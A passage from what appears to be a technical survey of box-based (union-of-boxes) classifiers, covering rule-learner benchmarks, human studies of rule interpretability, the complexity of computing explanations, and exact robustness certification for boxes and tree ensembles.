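| RRL | Weighted vote | 67.00 | 71.34 | 66.26 |
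| RL-Net | First matching rule decides | 63.53 | 66.64 | 52.49 |
| GradTree | Single decision tree | 60.76 | 61.51 | 51.82 |
| DR-Net | OR | 57.89 | 59.49 | 51.16 |

New weights helped every learner, although the gain for DR-Net was not significant. RRL (Rule-based Representation Learner) improved most even though it already used a weighted vote, so its gain must come from better weights and not from replacing an OR. The new weights also compensated for rare classes, which tends to raise macro-F1 and may explain part of the improvement.

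Random rules with learned weights beat every published differentiable rule learner in the study. A FLARE model with 100 random one-condition rules scored 71.26, and 30 random trees with up to 960 leaves in total scored 72.24, while RRL, the best of the published learners, scored 69.99 after tuning. But the result depends on the number and kind of random rules. In the table, which compares each learner with an equal number of random rules, the random rules score below the learner as published, and five to fourteen points below the learner's own rules with new weights.

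Searching for good rules matters most when there are many features. On Cora, a network of research papers described by the words they contain, search raised FLARE's accuracy from 45% to 71% with one way of describing neighbouring papers and from 52% to 73% with another. Random combinations of rare words apply to almost no papers, so the weighted vote has no matching rules to add up.

### Networks that keep the OR

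Perreault and colleagues train neural logic networks, which have a layer of ANDs followed by an OR for each class. A weight between −1 and 1 represents how likely a condition, or its opposite, is to belong to a rule. After training, an algorithm rounds each weight in turn to −1, 0 or 1, choosing whichever value gives the lower loss, and then deletes the weights that make no difference. The table compares the result with RRL and with XGBoost, a boosted-tree library, showing F1 in per cent with the average number of rules in brackets.

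| Task | Neural logic network (OR) | RRL (vote) | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 (8) | 100 (314) | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 (9) | 99.5 (462) | 99.3 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 (7) | 98.9 (35) | 99.0 |
| Wine | 94.4 (29) | 95.6 (39) | 98.2 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 (19) | 95.3 (101) | 87.9 |
| Census income | 65.4 (69) | 80.3 (2,855) | 70.5 |
| Balance scale, values as categories | 53.8 (72) | 78.8 (169) | 66.9 |

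The tic-tac-toe task is to decide whether X has won, and the network's eight rules are exactly the three rows, three columns and two diagonals. RRL also made no mistakes, but it used about 40 times as many rules, which on average included only six of the eight lines. The OR is as accurate as the vote or slightly less so on the first four tasks, but 15 to 25 points less accurate on the last three.

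Two details complicate the comparison. A rule in a neural logic network may allow several separate ranges of one feature, so a single rule can represent several boxes. RRL led XGBoost by ten points on the census data, but XGBoost led RRL by almost nine points on average across FLARE's 42 data sets.

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement of ANDs and ORs, but each unit is a weighted sum whose bias makes it behave roughly like one or the other. One trained AND unit in the paper has five conditions with weights of size 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2. It requires the first two conditions and a majority vote of the other three. The older method of converting units into logic deletes small weights and treats the rest as equal. At best, it turns this unit into one rule with all five conditions, which misses some positive inputs.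 Baugh and colleagues instead split the unit into three rules of four conditions each, which together match it exactly.

On data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, this reduced the F1 lost in conversion from 0.316 to 0.029. The converted model had about four rules and scored 0.971, while several standard methods scored 1.000. On a diabetes data set, the converted model scored 0.861 with 28 rules, compared with 0.889 for a random forest and 0.871 for a decision tree with more than 31,000 branches. The largest gap was on forest cover types, where it scored 0.823 and a random forest scored 0.942. For that data set, an ordinary neural network supplied the conditions, so the rules were not boxes in the original features.

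### Hyperblocks

Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, build boxes without gradient descent. Like Gabrys's agglomerative method, theirs starts with small boxes and merges two of the same class if the merged box contains no training example of another class. It then removes every limit it can without letting in such an example, and deletes boxes that cover few examples of their own.

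On breast-cancer data with nine features and 683 cases, the method averaged 96.6% accuracy with about ten boxes, compared with 96.9% for random forests and 93.5% for a decision tree. One box with four conditions contained 93% of the benign cases. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, 44 boxes with about 17 conditions each distinguished 2s from 7s with 98.9% accuracy.

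With all ten digits, the model grew to 2,534 boxes and 1.43 million conditions, or more than 560 per box, and its accuracy was 94.4%. Snyder and colleagues cite 99.77% for a convolutional neural network. The boxes covered only 70% of the test images, and the model classified the rest by a vote among the most similar training images. Where boxes of different classes overlap, each box's vote is inversely proportional to the number of boxes in its class, so hyperblocks don't join boxes purely by OR either.

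### Why ORs of boxes score lower

Boosted trees, which add up hard boxes, had the best average scores on both of FLARE's benchmarks, so axis-aligned faces are not the main obstacle on tabular data. The random trees with hard leaves scored slightly higher than the random soft rules, so soft limits are not essential either.

Training is difficult. An OR of fifteen rules can represent Monk's second problem exactly, but the neural logic network found only about half of them. Perreault and colleagues partly blame vanishing gradients. An AND multiplies many numbers between 0 and 1, so the product and its gradient can become too small to learn from. They add that RRL's weighted output helps gradients pass through the network, so RRL's higher scores may reflect easier training as well as a more flexible way of combining rules. DR-Net, which uses an OR, improved from 57.98 to 63.21 when Fumanal-Idocin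 and Andreu-Perez changed only how it calculated gradients. Replacing its OR with a weighted vote over the same rules had raised its score by only 1.60.

That second test probably understates the effect of the OR, because DR-Net learned its rules for use in an OR. A rule such as "age is young" is useful as part of a weighted vote, but it would make far too many mistakes if it were enough by itself to give a positive answer, so a learner that uses an OR is unlikely to learn it.

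On the balance-scale data, the OR has a limitation that better training cannot remove. The data set contains each of the 625 cases once, and a correct box for "balanced" contains only one of them. Correct boxes around the balanced training cases therefore never include a balanced test case. A vote can classify new cases correctly because it learns the points for "left weight = 4" from all the examples with that weight.

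Measuring how much of the gap on other data is due to the OR would require training hard boxes by the same method with both an OR output and a weighted vote. None of these four studies does this, and none includes HyperNN.

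## Whether boxes make a model understandable

The usual argument for box-based classifiers is that people can understand them because each box is a rule a person can read and the model is a list of such rules. Both premises are plausible for five boxes over familiar measurements, but much less so for thousands of boxes over pixels. The conclusion also depends on what "understand" means, since looking up an answer in a list of rules is easier than working out what would change the answer.

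### Reading one box

Tschernutter and colleagues trained a box-based policy on data from 1,056 patients in an HIV trial. The policy chooses between a combination of two drugs and one of those drugs alone. It recommends the combination to patients in any of five boxes, one of which has these limits:

- age from 23 to 40
- weight from 52.39 to 83.0 kg
- CD4 cell count from 450 to 630
- CD8 cell count from 370 to 978
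- Karnofsky score, which rates a patient's general condition from 0 to 100, of at least 90.

A doctor can easily check whether a patient fits this rule, but the rule gives no medical reason for a limit at 83 kg. The training method takes all its limits from values in the data, so 83 kg is the weight of one of the patients.

A rule is also hard to understand when its features are unclear. The hyperblock model for all ten handwritten digits has more than 560 pixel limits per box. Each limit is easy to state, but together they don't describe anything a person would recognise. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) therefore treats clarity as one criterion for choosing features.

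Familiar features can make people seem to understand a rule better than they do. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) ran a pilot with rules about diabetes and found that participants could guess the answers while hardly looking at the rules. For the main study, the researchers replaced feature names such as "age" and "BMI" with names of minerals.

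In a crowdsourced experiment in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), participants chose which of two rules they found more plausible. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and on two data sets they preferred longer ones, perhaps because extra conditions look like extra reasons. People may find a rule plausible without being able to use it.

### What people can do with a list of rules

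Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested three kinds of understanding by asking participants to predict a system's answer from its rules, check a proposed answer, or decide whether changing one input would affect the result. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of invented aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In the experiment on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

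Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. The kind of question had a larger effect. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change would affect the result than to predict an answer, and they made more mistakes. New concepts may also slow people down when a model's boxes set limits on features learned by another network, because readers first have to work out what those features mean.

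The results probably overstate what most people can do. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compared rule-based and weight-based explanations, left out 300 people who failed a comprehension test. Time limits made participants much less accurate in the pilot studies described in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018).

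Yuan and colleagues used a longer list, with 18 rules over eight features and at most three conditions per rule. They asked 338 people questions such as which prediction was most common among the rules that matched a high calcium value. Accuracy was close to 100%. People took over 40 seconds per question with a plain text list, but giving each feature its own column saved about 19 seconds. Boxes suit this layout, with one row per box and an empty cell wherever a feature has no limit. However, the questions were about the contents of the list, not about the model's answer for a particular case. The features also had only values such as "low" and "high", which are easier to compare than limits like 52.39 and 83.0.

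How interpretable people find rules depends on the alternative. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people rated a decision tree and a list of rules as more usable and interpretable than a small neural network, and worked faster with them. This is a weak test, since tracing a decision through a neural network is tedious. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), 30 participants found raw rules significantly harder to interpret than simpler displays of the same medical predictions, such as a list of the contributing factors.

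The arrangement of the rules also affects how easily people understand them. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists. A rule in an if-then-else list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so it can't be understood on its own. A union of boxes has the easier structure because the order of its boxes doesn't matter.

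Tschernutter and colleagues tested an actual union of boxes, the five-box HIV policy, by asking ten practitioners, most of them doctors, for their opinions of it. Nine rated its interpretability above the neutral score of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and nine said they would consider using it. On average, the practitioners slightly preferred a decision tree to the boxes. The researchers presented the boxes as their own new system and told respondents that the alternatives lacked theoretical guarantees, which may have raised the ratings. They did not test whether the practitioners could apply the policy correctly.

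### Overlapping and touching boxes

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) examines rule sets in which two rules can apply to the same input and predict different classes. A person who reads only one of these rules may expect the wrong answer. Boxes in a union for a single class cannot conflict in this way, because they all predict that class, but a list of the boxes can still mislead a reader.

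In the running example, the input (1.9, 1) is positive because it lies in box A, where the first feature has an upper limit of 2. Raising this feature to 2.1 would leave the answer positive, because (2.1, 1) lies in box B, but a reader who looked only at box A might expect a negative answer. A box gives sufficient conditions for a positive answer, but readers have to check the other boxes to find out what would change it. Lage and colleagues' participants found this kind of question the hardest.

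Overlap also makes a model harder to correct. If a doctor deletes a box because it seems medically wrong, the model's answer stays the same for every patient in that box who is also in another box.

### Explaining a negative answer

We can explain a positive answer by pointing to one box that contains the input, even in a model with a thousand boxes, but to explain a negative answer we have to find a violated limit in every box. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) points out that methods which learn rules for only one class therefore cannot give a succinct explanation for the others.

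Some negative answers have short explanations, however. No box in the HIV policy allows an age above 66, so being 70 rules out all five. A 35-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has a CD4 count of 430 is also outside every box. The CD4 count rules out three boxes, which allow either at most 411 or at least 437, and the weight rules out the other two, which require at least 81.8 kg. These two facts explain the negative answer, whereas each box that explains a positive answer has five to seven conditions. But a doctor who wants to verify the explanation still has to check all five boxes.

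With K boxes, explaining a negative answer takes at most K facts, because one violated limit per box is enough, but sometimes it takes all K. For the machine with ten pairs of components, one broken pair explains why it fails, but explaining why it works takes ten facts, one working component from each pair.

Tschernutter and colleagues suggest also learning boxes for the other class and keeping whichever version is more compact. This may shorten the list, but whichever class has no boxes would still lack one-box explanations. Using both lists would give every covered input such an explanation, but separately trained lists may contradict each other or leave some inputs uncovered.

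### When both answers have short explanations

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, ask which models have answers that can all be explained briefly. They work with yes-or-no features and define an abductive explanation as a set of features, none of them unnecessary, whose values guarantee the answer regardless of the other features. A model is k-AXp-interpretable if every input has an abductive explanation with at most k features.

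A contrastive explanation is a set of features, with none unnecessary, that can flip the answer when their values change. It can be much smaller than a set of features whose values guarantee the answer. For parity, changing any single feature flips the answer, but guaranteeing the answer requires fixing the values of all the features.

Their main result is that a model is k-AXp-interpretable exactly when boxes with at most k conditions each can describe both its positive and its negative region. For example, consider the rule

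(a AND b) OR (c AND d).

The answer is positive if both features in one pair are true, such as a and b, and negative if one feature in each pair is false, such as a and c, so k = 2 for both answers. The negative region takes four boxes, one for each way of choosing one feature from each pair. The standard decision-tree algorithm CART needed a tree of depth 4 for the same rule, so some of its paths list more conditions than an explanation needs.

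Cooper and colleagues also prove that if k features are always enough for an explanation, then kᵏ boxes are enough for the positive region, however many features the data have. The proof uses boxes from which no condition can be dropped. A positive and a negative box cannot overlap, so every positive box contradicts some condition of any given negative box. The negative box has at most k conditions, so at least 1/k of the positive boxes contradict the same one and therefore share a condition. Repeating this step among those boxes, with a negative box that the shared condition does not rule out, gives a second shared condition. After k steps, at least 1/kᵏ of all the positive boxes share the same k conditions. No box has more than k conditions, so these are all the same box, and there are at most kᵏ positive boxes in total.

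The limit is four boxes for k = 2 and 27 for k = 3, which a person could still read, but it is 46,656 for k = 6. A model can have short explanations and still need many boxes. For majority on 11 features, any six features with the same value explain the answer, but the positive region alone takes 462 boxes.

Cooper and colleagues find such models by arranging conditions in k rows and building each box from the first few conditions of one or more rows, with at most k conditions in total. This structure guarantees short explanations for both answers. On 11 data sets, the models' accuracy was broadly similar to that of decision trees of depth k, with large differences in some cases. The box model scored 79.6% on diabetes data with k = 4, against 77.4% for the tree. On tic-tac-toe with k = 5, it scored 75.5%, or 78.1% when trained on the other class, against 91.0% for the tree.

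### How hard explanations are to compute

A list of features explains a negative answer from a union of boxes if, for every box, at least one listed feature falls outside that box's limits. Checking a proposed list is easy, but finding the shortest one is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

When the model gives a positive answer, the box that contains the input immediately explains it. A shorter explanation may exist if other boxes cover the inputs that dropping a condition lets in. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that finding the smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when the model is a DNF, which is a union of boxes. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in those two classes.

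Bassan and colleagues study ensembles of decision trees, linear models and neural networks. They call a model interpretable if a computer can quickly find explanations of its answers. The table gives the results for trees, whose ensembles combine boxes by voting. Here "fast" means in polynomial time, and #P is a class of counting problems at least as hard as those in NP.

| Question about an answer | One tree | Many trees | Fixed number of trees |
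|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee it? | fast | coNP-complete | fast |
| What is the fewest features that could change it? | fast | NP-complete | fast |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard |
| If only these features stay fixed, how often does it stay the same? | fast | #P-complete | fast |
| How much did each feature contribute (its Shapley value)? | fast | #P-hard | fast |

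With many trees, all five problems remain hard even if each tree has a constant size. Using fewer trees helps, because the running time of the fast algorithms grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with eight leaves each have 512 combinations of leaves, but a hundred such trees have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For ensembles of linear models, most of these problems are already hard with two models, and the third problem is hard with five.

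Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. This makes explanations easier to compute, but a deep tree can give a person a very long list of boxes to read. These are worst-case results, so a program may still find explanations quickly for a particular ensemble.

### Boxes that explain other models

Boxes can also explain the answers of a model that is not made of boxes. An interval explanation is a box around an input, chosen so that a neural network provably gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) object in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that these boxes miss relationships between features. When they plotted interval explanations for two features at a time, some were rectangles, but others were only lines or single points.

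Suppose a network answers "positive" when two features differ by at most 0.1, and the input is (0.5, 0.5). Algorithms for interval explanations widen the limits on one feature at a time. With the second feature fixed at 0.5, the first can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The second feature then cannot move at all, because any increase would put it more than 0.1 from 0.4, and any decrease would put it more than 0.1 from 0.6. The explanation is a line segment, although the square [0.45, 0.55] × [0.45, 0.55] would also have been valid.

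Labbaf and colleagues instead allow conditions that combine features, such as 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 7. They tested both approaches on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. The table gives averages per patient and includes explanations that simply fix some features at their original values.

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed | Conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 38% | 8.1 | 0.08 s |
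| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 0.53 s |
| Combined features | 100% | 51.0 | 0.04 s |

The reply to the objection is that intervals are easier to read, and Labbaf and colleagues agree that interval formulas are simpler. Their explanations have over five times as many conditions as the interval formulas, and each condition can involve several features with different weights. An extra step that fully simplifies the explanations reduced the average from 51 conditions to 6.4, fewer than for intervals, but took about eight seconds per patient. It ran out of time on their networks for obesity and handwritten digits.

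A union-of-boxes classifier avoids the problem of shrinking explanations for its positive answers, because the box that contains the input is already an interval explanation. But if the true boundary is slanted, the relationship between the features is still hard to see. Each of the ten boxes in a staircase for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 is easy to read, but a reader has to compare their limits to notice the trade-off between the two features, which the inequality itself makes obvious.

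## What can be certified exactly for a union of boxes

The classifier gives a positive answer for every input inside one of its boxes, so each box is a certificate. An ℓ∞ ball is also a box, and any overlap between two boxes is a box too. On each feature, the overlap runs from the larger of the two lower limits to the smaller of the two upper limits. A few comparisons per feature therefore show whether a ball lies inside a given box, partly overlaps it or misses it.

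For negative inputs, such comparisons give the exact robust radius. For positive inputs, they may give a radius that is too small, because several boxes can together cover a ball that no single box contains. In the worst case, checking whether the boxes cover a ball is as hard as verifying a ReLU network.

### Negative inputs

A negative input becomes positive when a change brings all its features within the limits of some box. The ℓ∞ distance from an input x to box k is the largest amount by which x violates any of the box's limits:

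D_k(x) = max over j of max(l_kj − x_j, x_j − u_kj, 0).

The robust radius of a negative input is the smallest of these distances over all M boxes. In the running example, the input (5, 4) is at distance 3 from box A and 2 from box B, so its robust radius is 2, as found earlier.

The calculation takes 2Md subtractions, or 200,000 for 1,000 boxes and 100 features, and it makes no difference whether the boxes overlap. The result equals the max–min score g with its sign reversed. (Because boxes include their faces, the ball of radius exactly 2 around (5, 4) contains a positive input, but every smaller ball is entirely negative.)

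Robustness can also be certified with other measures of distance. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, consider an attacker who can change only a few pixels of an image, but by any amount. Their classifier, Box-NN, has boxes for each class and assigns an image to the class of the nearest box, measuring distance as the number of pixels outside the box's limits.

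Suppose an image is 3 pixels from the nearest box for "2" and 11 pixels from the nearest box for "7", with all other classes further away. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1, so it narrows the gap of 8 by at most 2, and the answer stays "2" if the attacker changes fewer than 4 pixels. The true radius may be larger, since one change rarely moves the image both away from "2" and towards "7". Earlier methods took a vote over many subsets of the pixels. Pal and colleagues report better certified robustness than those methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

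### Positive inputs

For a classifier with a single box, the robust radius of a positive input is its smallest slack. The input (1.5, 0.4) in box A has slacks of 1.5 and 0.5 in the first feature and 0.4 and 1.6 in the second, so its radius would be 0.4 if A were the only box.

With several boxes, the score g is the largest of their smallest slacks. The ball of radius g around the input lies inside one box, so the certificate is valid, but g may be much smaller than the true robust radius. For example, the input (1.9, 1) is 0.1 from the right face of box A and lies outside box B, so g is 0.1. But the positive region continues into B, and the ball of radius 1 around the input, [0.9, 2.9] × [0, 2], is entirely positive. Any larger ball extends above x₂ = 2, outside the region, so the true robust radius is 1, ten times g.

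Merging A and B into [0, 4] × [0, 2] solves the problem here, since the smallest slack in the merged box is 1. The general method uses maximal boxes, which are boxes in the positive region that are not contained in any larger box in that region. A ball is a box, so every entirely positive ball lies inside some maximal box. Therefore, calculating g from all the maximal boxes instead of the original ones gives the exact radius.

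However, a short list of boxes can have a very large number of maximal boxes. Suppose there are 20 pairs of yes-or-no features, (a₁, b₁) to (a₂₀, b₂₀), and 21 boxes. One box requires every a to be 1, and each of the others requires aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 1 for one pair. We can form a new box by choosing one feature from each pair and requiring all the chosen features to be 1. Every input in this new box is positive. If all its a's are 1, it lies in the first box. If some aᵢ is 0, the chosen feature in that pair must be bᵢ, so the input lies in that pair's box. The new box is also maximal, because dropping any requirement would include a negative input. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose the features, so there are more than a million maximal boxes.

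In some models, exact radii are easy for positive inputs as well:

- **Separated boxes.** If no two boxes touch or overlap, a ball that extends over several boxes must include negative inputs in the gaps between them. An entirely positive ball therefore lies in one box, and g is exact. The learning method by Stadtländer and colleagues produces boxes like this, because it keeps them a minimum distance apart.
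- **Boxes for both classes.** If a second list of boxes describes the negative region, the robust radius of a positive input is its distance to the nearest box in that list. A decision tree provides both lists, since each leaf is a box with a class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use this to calculate the exact radius for a single tree in time proportional to its number of nodes.

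A union of boxes usually lists boxes only for the positive class, and a list for the negative class may be too long to write down. Cooper and colleagues give an example with k boxes of k conditions each, where no two boxes share a feature. Describing the negative region then takes kᵏ boxes, which is ten billion when k is ten.

### Why checking coverage is hard

Deciding whether a union of boxes covers a given ball is coNP-complete. If the union does not cover the ball, any input in the ball that lies outside every box proves it. One such input has a short description, because each of its coordinates can be a limit of a box or of the ball, or the midpoint between two neighbouring limits. Checking that it lies outside all M boxes in d dimensions takes at most 2Md comparisons.

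The hardness proof starts from DNF tautology, the problem of deciding whether an OR of ANDs is true for every setting of its variables. *Complexity Results for Implication Bases of Convex Geometries* (2022) describes this problem as coNP-complete and as the dual of satisfiability. Each variable becomes a feature between 0 and 1, so the unit cube is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every feature is ½. Each AND becomes a box that spans ½ to 1 on variables that must be true, 0 to ½ on variables that must be false, and 0 to 1 on the rest.

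If some setting makes the formula false, it violates a condition in every AND, so the corresponding corner of the cube lies in no box. If every setting makes the formula true, then rounding each feature of any input in the cube to 0 or 1, with ½ rounded up, gives a setting that satisfies at least one AND, and the original input lies in that AND's box. The boxes therefore cover the cube exactly when the formula is a tautology.

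For example, "(a AND b) OR (NOT a) OR (NOT b)" gives three boxes, a quarter and two halves of the unit square, which together cover it. Without "NOT b", the boxes don't cover inputs with a above ½ and b below ½.

The construction also implies that estimating the radius is hard. The centre of the cube lies in every box, because ½ is allowed whether a variable must be true or false. If the formula is a tautology, the centre's robust radius is ½. Otherwise, some setting makes the formula false, and moving every feature slightly from ½ towards its value in that setting takes the point out of every box, so the radius is 0. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always tell these two cases apart, so none can guarantee even a rough estimate of the radius. The score g is 0 in both cases.

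In *Irreducible Subcube Partitions*, Filmus, Hirsch and colleagues (2022) describe the problem with yes-or-no features as "just SAT in disguise". A satisfiability solver can therefore be used to search for an input that no box covers. Each box becomes one clause, which requires the input to violate at least one of the box's limits. Such solvers can be fast on large formulas, but this is not guaranteed.

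*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard to tell whether a set of rules gives every input the same class. The proof uses formulas with three conditions per AND, so the worst case remains even when boxes are short and readable. The problem becomes easy when each box has at most two finite limits. An uncovered input then has to violate one of two limits for each box, and satisfiability with two options per clause can be solved in polynomial time.

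Coverage also makes it hard to shorten the explanation of a positive answer. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an explanation without unnecessary features for sets of rules, even if the explanation need not be the smallest.

Certification is also coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so axis-aligned faces alone do not make the worst case easier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that research on neural networks now concentrates on incomplete methods because of this difficulty. Such methods can fail to certify a ball that is safe. The score g is an incomplete method for boxes.

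### When few faces cut the ball

The hard examples need many features and many boxes that cut the same ball. A verifier can first discard every box that misses the ball, then ignore any feature on which no remaining box has a limit strictly inside the ball's range. If only five of a thousand boxes reach the ball, and their faces cut it in only three features, the problem reduces to five boxes in three dimensions.

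Geometers have studied this problem for a fixed number of features. *On the quantum time complexity of divide and conquer* (2023) calls it Klee's coverage problem, a special case of Klee's measure problem, which is to compute the volume of a union of boxes. For M boxes, this takes on the order of M·log M steps with two features. With d features, where d is at least three, an algorithm by Chan takes on the order of M^(d/2) steps. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 boxes would take a million steps with four features and 10¹⁵ with ten.

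*Joins via Geometric Resolutions* (2014) gives a faster algorithm for checking coverage when a few of the boxes already cover everything, because the running time depends on the size of that smaller set. For measuring volume, the exponent probably has to grow in proportion to the number of features, d. *Bringing Order to Special Cases of Klee's Measure Problem* (2013) reports that no algorithm can avoid this growth under a standard assumption.

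A coverage test gives a yes-or-no result for one radius, but repeated tests can find the exact robust radius. The region's boundary consists of box faces, so the radius must equal the distance from the input's value on some feature to a box's limit on that feature. There are at most 2Md such distances, and each test can rule out half of those that remain, so 18 tests are enough for 1,000 boxes and 100 features.

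### Adding up volumes

Coverage is easy to check when the boxes do not overlap, even if they touch. The intersection of each box with the ball is itself a box, so its volume is the product of its side lengths. If these volumes add up to the volume of the ball, the boxes cover it. This works because the boxes include their faces, so any uncovered input is surrounded by other uncovered inputs, and any gap therefore has positive volume.

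The ball of radius 1 around the input (1.9, 1) has an area of 4. Box A covers 1.1 × 2 = 2.2 of it and box B covers 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which adds up to 4, so the ball is safe. The ball of radius 1.1 has an area of 4.84, but A and B cover only 2.4 + 2 = 4.4 of it, so it contains negative inputs. The test takes time proportional to Md.

For yes-or-no features, a box with c conditions contains a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of all inputs, so non-overlapping boxes cover every input exactly when these fractions add up to 1. Filmus and colleagues give this result and credit it to Iwama.

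The arithmetic must be exact, since rounding could hide a small gap. With 784 pixels and a radius of 0.01, the ball's volume is about 10⁻¹³³², far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. Programs can avoid this by using exact fractions and dividing each side length by the ball's side length.

The test fails if boxes overlap, because it counts the shared part more than once. For example, if a list contains box A twice and omits B, the volumes for the ball of radius 1 around (2, 1) add up to 2 + 2 = 4, the full area of the ball, although its right half is negative.

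*Maximum Volume Subset Selection for Anchored Boxes* (2018) notes that computing the exact volume of a union of overlapping boxes is NP-hard when the number of features is unrestricted, although fast randomised algorithms can approximate it. *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (2024) makes high-precision approximation faster for a fixed number of features. However, an approximate volume does not certify that the boxes cover the whole cube. If the boxes encode a formula with 50 variables that is false for just one setting, they leave only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the cube uncovered, and an estimate of the volume to within 1% would miss this.

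Another option is to rewrite overlapping boxes as non-overlapping ones, but this can make the list much longer. For example, ten overlapping boxes describe the failure of the machine with ten pairs of components. To avoid overlaps, the boxes for each pair must exclude the cases where an earlier pair is broken, so each pair needs twice as many boxes as the previous one. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 boxes.

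No shorter list of non-overlapping boxes exists. The proof uses a table with a row for each possible state of ten components, one from each pair, and a column for each possible state of the other ten. An entry is 1 if the machine fails and 0 if it works. This table has rank 1,023 as a matrix, whereas the table for a single box has rank 1. The tables of the non-overlapping boxes add up to the full table, so there must be at least 1,023 boxes.

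### Certifying a weighted vote

An OR is a special case of a weighted vote, so certifying votes is in general at least as hard as certifying ORs. But votes among one-feature rules are easy to certify for ℓ∞ balls. Each feature can move within its range independently of the others, so we can find the lowest total score of the rules on each feature separately and add the results. If the sum plus the bias is above 0, the whole ball is positive.

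Evaluating one point is enough to certify the vote of 990 rules that approximates the half-space x₁ + … + x₁₀ ≥ 5 on the ball of radius 0.09 around an input whose features all equal 0.6. All the weights are positive, so the score is lowest where every feature equals 0.51. The features sum to 5.1 there, and the score is within 0.05 of 5.1 − 5 = 0.1, so it is positive throughout the ball. By comparison, the OR described earlier for this half-space has 10¹⁸ boxes.

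*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) provides robustness guarantees for boosted one-split trees, which are votes among one-feature rules. It also derives a bound for larger trees, where features interact and the lowest scores on two features may require a combination of leaves that no single input can reach.

To certify a positive input for an ensemble of K trees, a verifier must show that no input in the ball reaches leaves whose values add up to 0 or less. Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. Each leaf whose box meets the ball becomes a node, and an edge connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is connected, and a clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to a combination of leaves that some input in the ball can reach.

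This works because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all the boxes share a point. For each feature, consider the box with the largest lower limit and the box with the smallest upper limit. These two boxes overlap or are the same box, so the lower limit cannot exceed the upper one, and every box allows the values between them. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in all the boxes. Regions with slanted faces can lack this property. For example, three thin strips along the sides of a triangle overlap in pairs at the corners, but no point lies in all three. The polytopes of a ReLU network can also overlap in pairs without sharing a common point, so axis-aligned faces do simplify verification in this case.

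For K trees with at most n leaves each, the exact method takes min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)ᵈ)} steps. With 100 trees of eight leaves, the second bound is about 2.6 million for two features (d = 2) and about 10³² for ten, while the first is 2 × 10⁹⁰ in both cases. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, citing Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph. This also follows from the coverage proof, because a tree with four leaves can represent a box with three conditions.

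### Faster bounds for tree ensembles

A verifier that cannot examine every combination can add up the values of the worst reachable leaf in each tree. If the sum is positive, the ball is safe. Otherwise the ball may still be safe, because the worst leaves may be incompatible, meaning that no single input reaches all of them. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three trees that split the same feature at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17.

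In a simplified version, suppose the feature equals 11 and can change by up to 2, so it ranges from 9 to 13. The first tree votes −1 at or below 10 and +1 above 10. The second votes −1 above 12 and +1 otherwise. The third votes +1 throughout the range. Adding each tree's worst vote gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which suggests a possible counterexample. But no value is both at most 10 and above 12, so the first two votes always sum to at least 0, and the true minimum total is +1.

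Chen and colleagues' faster method merges trees in small groups to rule out incompatible leaves within each group, then adds up the worst value from each group. The bound improves as the groups grow, and users can stop at any time. On a boosted ensemble of 200 trees trained to be robust on MNIST, the method certified 78% of the test images at a radius of 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact mixed-integer programming method.

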